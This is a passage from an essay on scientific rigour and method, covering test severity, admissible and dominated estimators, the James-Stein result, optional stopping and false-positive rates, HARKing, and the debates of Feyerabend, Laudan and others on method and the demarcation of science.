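The 99% figure did not require a mathematical theory of memory. To calculate severity, researchers need to know how often a test would favour a claim if the claim were false, and random assignment can let them work this out for a claim about an average. But a test of an equation can be very weak, as it is when psychologists re-estimate the equation's parameters for every experiment.

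Researchers can also rank some tests without calculating anything. Suppose they might accept any of these results as support for the claim that multivitamins improve memory:

- **A:** At least one of several memory scores improves.
- **B:** Immediate recall, chosen in advance from those scores, improves.
- **C:** Both immediate and delayed recall improve.

Any set of data that satisfies C also satisfies B, and any that satisfies B also satisfies A. If the claim is false, then

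P(C) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A)

whatever the individual probabilities are. C is therefore at least as hard for a false claim to pass as B, and B at least as hard as A. The trial's results satisfied B but not C.

This method can't rank every pair of tests. Improvement in immediate recall in two countries doesn't imply improvement in both kinds of recall in one country, or the reverse, so either could be the more demanding result. To compare them, researchers would need estimates of the probabilities, or a judgement about which mistakes are more likely.

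Röntgen's discovery of X-rays also shows that a test can be severe without a numerical prediction. The glow he saw might have come from cathode rays, which physicists already knew about. But cathode rays travel only a few centimetres through air and bend near a magnet. Röntgen's rays made a screen glow two metres away, and he could not bend them with a magnet. If they had been cathode rays, both tests would almost certainly have shown it.

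### The unwritten standard in physics

Physicists do not have an agreed written definition of rigour either. The cosmologist James Peebles argues that they follow a shared philosophy which they rarely state. Peebles, in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, sets out four assumptions that he thinks most of them would accept:

- The world follows rules that people can discover in successive approximations.
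- A useful theory gives reliable numerical predictions that agree with reliable, repeatable measurements, within the uncertainties of both.
- Physics advances through more numerous, varied and precise agreements of this kind, and occasionally through a better theory that includes older ones as approximations.
- This research is moving towards a single reality that exists independently of anyone's mind.

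Peebles describes these as working hypotheses that physicists would change if the evidence required it. He bases his account on his own experience and his reading of history, so it doesn't show how many physicists agree.

He leaves out falsifiability, although it is one of the nine criteria in the US order. By the 1930s, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had passed many laboratory tests, and engineers relied on it for telegraph cables and electric trams. But it failed when physicists applied it to atoms, which, strictly speaking, falsified it. Physicists kept it as a useful approximation and developed quantum electrodynamics, which includes it as a limiting case. Evidently, physicists do not discard a theory whenever it fails a test. This need not conflict with the OSTP criterion, which asks for hypotheses that a study could reject.

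Peebles still considers tests essential, because people can invent a theory to fit almost any set of known facts. He gives most weight to predictions that nobody considered when building the theory. As a rough guide, he finds a theory plausible if it makes more successful, independent predictions than it has adjustable parameters. He also values agreement between very different methods, such as astronomical and laboratory measurements of the speed of light. Lupia and colleagues similarly argue for judging the link between smoking and cancer by the combined evidence.

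Much of this standard depends on the word "reliable", which Peebles applies to both predictions and measurements without saying how to decide what qualifies. Physicists faced that decision when CMD-3 disagreed with earlier collision experiments. They had precise numbers and detailed error budgets, but no rule for deciding which measurements to trust.

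## Ruling out wrong methods without agreeing on a right one

Physicists had no rule for deciding which collision experiments to trust, but all of them would have rejected a made-up measurement. The puzzle is what standard makes a method wrong when nobody can say what the right method is.

We can tell that 17 × 23 is not 392 without working out the right answer, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. The same check would not rule out 393, which is also wrong. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1983) made the same point about definitions of science. If science has a necessary condition, we can rule out whatever fails it, but something that meets the condition may still not be science.

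### Dominated methods

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, supplies a check of this kind. Statisticians first choose a loss, a measure of how bad an error is, such as the square of the error. A method's risk is its average loss over many repetitions, which usually depends on the unknown true value, θ. Method A dominates method B if

risk of A ≤ risk of B for every θ

and A's risk is lower for at least one θ. A method is admissible if no other method dominates it.

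Suppose a researcher has 100 independent observations of a quantity, with a standard deviation of 10, but estimates the mean from only the first 50. The variance of this estimate is 10²/50, or 2. The average of all 100 has a variance of 10²/100, or 1. Both estimates are unbiased, so their variances are also their average squared errors. The researcher should therefore reject the first method, even without knowing the true mean. The table compares both methods with two others.

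| Method | Average squared error if the true mean is 0 | If it is 1 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the average of all 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always answer 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

If errors follow a normal distribution, all the methods except the average of the first 50 are admissible. Admissibility is a very weak recommendation, because even "always answer 0" is admissible. That answer has no error when the true mean is 0, and no method that uses the data can match that.

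In the 1940s Abraham Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible method is either one that a Bayesian could use with some prior belief or a limit of such methods. Halving the average, for example, suits someone who expected the true mean to lie within about 1 of zero. The theorem does not determine which prior belief to hold.

The case against using only the first 50 observations also rests on assumptions. Suppose the instrument drifted halfway through, so that the last 50 readings are too high by b. The average of all 100 is then too high by b/2, and its average squared error is 1 + b²/4. If b is more than 2, the first 50 give a better estimate. Stopping at 50 may also be sensible if the researcher has not yet collected the last 50 observations and the loss includes the cost of collecting them.

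### Stein's result

Dominance can also rule out a method that seems beyond criticism. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein considered how to estimate several quantities at once from one reading of each. The obvious method is to use each reading as the estimate of its own quantity. Stein proved that other methods dominate this one when there are three or more quantities, errors are normal, and the loss is the total squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated.

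In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple example. If k readings each have a standard error of 1, and S is the sum of their squares, the estimate for a reading x is

(1 − (k − 2)/S) × x

Suppose ten readings have squares that add up to S = 40. The multiplier is 1 − 8/40, or 0.8, so every estimate moves a fifth of the way towards zero. This helps because random errors add k to S on average, so the readings as a group tend to lie too far from zero. With ten quantities, the obvious method has a risk of 10. The new method's risk is 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises towards 10, but stays below it, as they move away from zero.

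Moving the estimates towards some other fixed point would also beat the obvious method, so the proof rules out that method without establishing which one should replace it. James and Stein's formula is also inadmissible. If S were 4, the multiplier would be −1 and every estimate would have the wrong sign. Replacing negative multipliers with zero lowers the risk, but even this version is inadmissible.

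A dominated method can therefore be respectable, and whether a method is dominated depends heavily on the loss. James and Stein's formula lowers the total error but can increase the error for one quantity. A physicist who cares only about the muon's magnetic moment has no reason to adjust the estimate because of nine unrelated readings. For a single quantity, the ordinary average is admissible.

### Stopping at the first success

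Researchers can also use error rates to rule out methods. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished between rejecting a true hypothesis (a type I error) and accepting a false one (a type II error). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, the consequences of each error determine which is more important to avoid. Researchers who disagree about those consequences can still check whether a test has the error rate its user reports.

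Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a researcher collects data in five equal batches. After each batch, the researcher tests all the data so far at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. If y₁ is the standardised result of the first batch alone, y₂ that of the second, and so on, the test statistic after k batches is

zₖ = (y₁ + … + yₖ)/√k

Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Because later tests reuse the earlier data, the actual chance is about 14%.

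| Maximum number of tests | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A researcher who could continue for ever would be certain to find a significant result eventually.

Statisticians have several ways to correct this. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that researchers use the same stricter threshold every time, which for five tests is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the fifth test. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock's makes it easier to stop early, while O'Brien and Fleming's loses less power at the final test. A statistician can prefer either method and still conclude that testing five times at 1.96 raises the overall false-positive rate above 5%.

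### Whether the stopping rule matters

Many Bayesians deny that the figure of 14% has any bearing on the evidence. They want to know how probable a hypothesis is given the data, and they calculate this from a prior probability and the likelihood. If the decision to stop depends only on data the researcher has already seen, then

P(data and stopping; θ) = P(data; θ) × P(stopping, given the data)

The last factor does not depend on θ, so it cancels out when a Bayesian compares hypotheses.

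Suppose two researchers each toss a coin 12 times and get 9 heads and 3 tails. The first planned to toss it 12 times. A fair coin would produce at least 9 heads 7.3% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. The second planned to stop at the third tail. With a fair coin, this would take at least 12 tosses only 3.3% of the time, so the same result is significant. If p is the probability of heads, the likelihood is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ in both cases, so a Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from both experiments.

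Repeated testing can mislead Bayesians too. If they start with a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes alike, they can keep collecting data until a 95% interval excludes zero, even when the true effect is zero. They can limit this risk by specifying an alternative to zero in advance and claiming an effect only if the data are at least 20 times as probable under that alternative as under zero. If the true effect is zero, the chance of reaching this ratio is at most 1 in 20, however often they look.

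People who disagree about the right method therefore also disagree about which methods are wrong. A frequentist, who judges methods by their long-run error rates, would call uncorrected repeated testing wrong, and a Bayesian might not. But both can verify the 14% error rate, and both would object to a researcher who reported it as 5%.

Some Bayesians would reject the premise that nobody can identify the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that the evidence always determines one exactly right probability. His example is a breast cancer screening test, which works like Howson's disease test. He calculates from the frequency of the cancer and the test's error rates that a woman with a positive result has a 7.5% chance of having cancer, and he considers 7.4% and 7.6% mistakes. But his example supplies these numbers. Yudkowsky says that when nobody knows the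 prior probability, people must guess it as well as they can, which does not help two people whose guesses differ.

One reader pointed out in the comments that some rules of probability are useful even without numbers. For example, the probability that multivitamins improve memory by making people more attentive can't be higher than the probability that they improve memory at all. Anyone who thinks otherwise has made a mistake, whether or not multivitamins improve memory.

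### Faults on any view

Bayesians and frequentists agree that a test is useless if it gives the same result whether or not a claim is true. For a Bayesian, the result is equally probable either way, so it leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. For a frequentist, the test is no more likely to detect a real effect than to report one that does not exist. In Mayo's terms, a claim that passes it has not passed a severe test.

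Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* retells a story from Karl Popper. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that this experience was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler could have explained any case this way, each explanation multiplied the odds that his theory was true by 1, so a thousand of them left the odds unchanged.

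An invented measurement can't be evidence about a treatment, even if the number happens to be right, because it doesn't depend on what the treatment does. Agreement with other research doesn't show that a result is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) observes that scientists who commit fraud to advance their careers usually try to match established theories, because a surprising result is more likely to expose them.

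### Hypotheses formed after the results

Forming a hypothesis after seeing the data is only sometimes a fault. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first, which is misleading on any view. If the researcher says the hypothesis came after the data, the harm depends on how freely they could choose the hypothesis and which data they use to test it.

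Suppose a researcher measures 20 independent outcomes in 100 people, and the treatment affects none of them. Each outcome has a standard deviation of 10 and a true average of zero. In the first 50 people, the largest of the 20 averages will typically be about 2.6. If the researcher forms a hypothesis about that outcome and estimates its average from all 100 people, the estimate will be about 1.3 too high, with an average squared error of 2.4. Using only the last 50 people removes the bias and reduces the average squared error to 2.

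Ignoring half the data was indefensible in the earlier example, but here it gives a better estimate. If the treatment affected one outcome so strongly that the researcher would have picked that outcome anyway, using all 100 people would once again be better.

Results known before a theory was proposed can be strong evidence for it. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the same figure from general relativity, which had no number he could have adjusted to force the agreement.

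The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a series of theories rather than a single hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a research programme degenerating if its new theories only fit known facts, and progressive if they made surprising predictions that proved correct.

Chris Drummond (2008), in *Finding a Balance between Anarchy and Orthodoxy*, criticised the textbook rule that scientists must not revise a hypothesis after the experiment. Machine learning researchers commonly trained two algorithms on many standard data sets and applied a significance test to a single performance measure to choose the better one. Drummond thought this encouraged researchers to test minor hypotheses, such as that one algorithm beats another, instead of finding out why some methods work. He considered sampling variation the field's smallest problem. He wanted researchers to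 publish more exploratory experiments without abandoning standards altogether.

### Feyerabend's case against fixed rules

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1993) argued in *Against Method* that for every rule of method, however reasonable, there are circumstances in which scientists should ignore it or even do the opposite.

One rule he criticized was that new theories must agree with well-confirmed ones. According to Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration decreases with height, by about 0.003% over 100 metres. This difference was far too small to measure at the time, so the same observations supported both theories. The rule would have excluded Newton's theory merely because Galileo's law came first.

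Feyerabend added that scientists may need a rival theory to recognise the evidence against an accepted one. Tiny particles suspended in a liquid jitter constantly, which contradicts the original form of the second law of thermodynamics. He guessed that physicists would have dismissed the jittering as a curiosity if nobody had developed the theory that heat is the motion of molecules.

Feyerabend's main example was Galileo's defence of Copernicus. Opponents argued that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land far behind it. By their reasoning, using modern figures, a stone dropped from a 50-metre tower in Italy would land about a kilometre from its foot. Galileo answered with a new account of motion, in which the stone shares the Earth's movement. He also relied on a telescope, though he had no theory to explain why it should show the sky accurately, and the first observations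 through it were blurred and contradictory. Feyerabend concluded that the Copernican theory survived only because its supporters broke the accepted rules.

Feyerabend described his slogan "anything goes" as "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history", and did not offer it as a new rule. He also argued that the success of science was no reason to quantify human behaviour, because quantification works in some cases and fails in others. He noted that even in astronomy, researchers studying the stability of the planetary system had replaced some calculations with qualitative methods.

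As a student, Feyerabend helped Felix Ehrenhaft, an outsider among physicists who had disputed Millikan's oil-drop results, set up experiments that theorists refused to take seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* connects this experience with his later view that people can tell a charlatan from a revolutionary only in hindsight.

### Replies to Feyerabend

Even if Feyerabend's history is largely right and every rule fails in some circumstances, some methods may still be wrong in any given situation. Laudan says in *For method* that most attacks on methodology claim either that its rules leave the choice between theories wide open or that they are too vague to forbid anything. The first claim is compatible with ruling methods out, since a rule can leave many options open and still exclude some. The second applies to advice such as "prefer simple theories", but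 not to a limit on false positives.

Laudan also proposed that methodological rules are conditional advice about how to achieve an aim. A few exceptions do not refute such advice, just as a smoker who lives to 100 does not refute the advice to avoid smoking. On this view, we can learn from the historical record which methods tend to work. The philosopher John Worrall objected that learning from the record already requires a rule for weighing evidence, and that using the record to justify that rule would be circular. A mathematical result such as the 14% figure avoids this problem, although we still need history or experience to judge whether its assumptions fit a particular study.

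Another reply is that working on a theory is different from accepting it. Galileo could reasonably pursue an idea that the evidence seemed to contradict, but he could not justifiably report that the evidence already supported it. Feyerabend wanted to abolish the related distinction between discovering a theory and justifying it because he thought it played no part in scientific practice. But the distinction matters in the example with 20 outcomes, where the data that suggested the hypothesis gave a biased estimate of the effect.

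The telescope is also a weaker example than it seems. Galileo's contemporaries could test it by looking at distant buildings and ships, then going closer to check what they had seen. By 1611 Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed several of his observations with their own instruments. They had no complete theory of the telescope, but people can check that an instrument works without one.

### Laudan and the boundary of science

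Laudan defended method against Feyerabend, but he thought philosophers should stop looking for a boundary between science and non-science. Aristotle had distinguished science by its certainty, but by the mid-nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that scientific theories could be wrong. Philosophers then looked for a method that all scientists shared, and could not agree on one.

Twentieth-century proposals did no better than earlier ones at separating science from non-science. Some philosophers required scientific statements to be verifiable, but the claim that the Earth is flat is verifiable in principle. Popper required them to be falsifiable, but a crank's theory meets that requirement if he can name an observation that would change his mind. Requiring claims to be well tested excludes new conjectures in physics and also lets in a carpenter's knowledge that a mitre joint is stronger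 than a flush joint.

Laudan concluded that the fields we call sciences probably share no special feature that makes their claims trustworthy. He recommended dropping the word "pseudo-science" and asking what evidence supports each claim. He still distinguished reliable from unreliable knowledge, so his argument is not a defence of fabricated data or useless tests.

Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, replies that Laudan confused the boundary between science and other respectable sources of knowledge, such as history or everyday reasoning, with the boundary between science and pseudoscience. Boudry agrees that the first is blurred and unimportant. The carpenter's joint is not a counterexample to the second, because nobody thinks carpenters are frauds. Boudry also values describing pseudoscience before settling what justifies belief in real science. People who promote a theory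 without good evidence have to protect it, so he expects them to share recognisable habits, such as treating apparent refutations as confirmations.

Pigliucci accepts that no short list of conditions defines science, but points out that the same is true of games. Most games have a winner, for example, but solitaire doesn't have to. He would rate fields by how strong their evidence is and how sound their theories are. Particle physics does well on both, string theory has sophisticated mathematics but little evidence, and astrology does badly on both.

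Laudan objected that Popper's degrees of testability allow us to compare two theories only when one implies the other. Pigliucci answers that scientists now have statistical methods for comparing theories when neither implies the other, although he admits that any numerical scale for whole fields would be controversial.

Philosophers agree much more about which particular fields are scientific than about the general criteria for science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Popper and Kuhn both denied that astrology was a science, for example, but rejected each other's reasons. Kuhn thought astrologers had no puzzles to solve, because they could do nothing constructive with a failed prediction, while an astronomer could measure again or adjust the theory. Popper thought astrologers did solve puzzles. This agreement about cases is some evidence that people can recognise bad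 methods without a shared definition of good ones. But experts can also agree on a mistake, as most geologists did when they dismissed continental drift for several decades.

Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, notes that Popper's metaphor of demarcation still dominates the debate. The metaphor can mislead because anyone can see which side of a marked border a house is on, but judging a scientific claim usually takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a statistician can prove that an average of 100 comparable readings is better than an average of 50, but someone who knows the instrument has to judge whether the readings are comparable.
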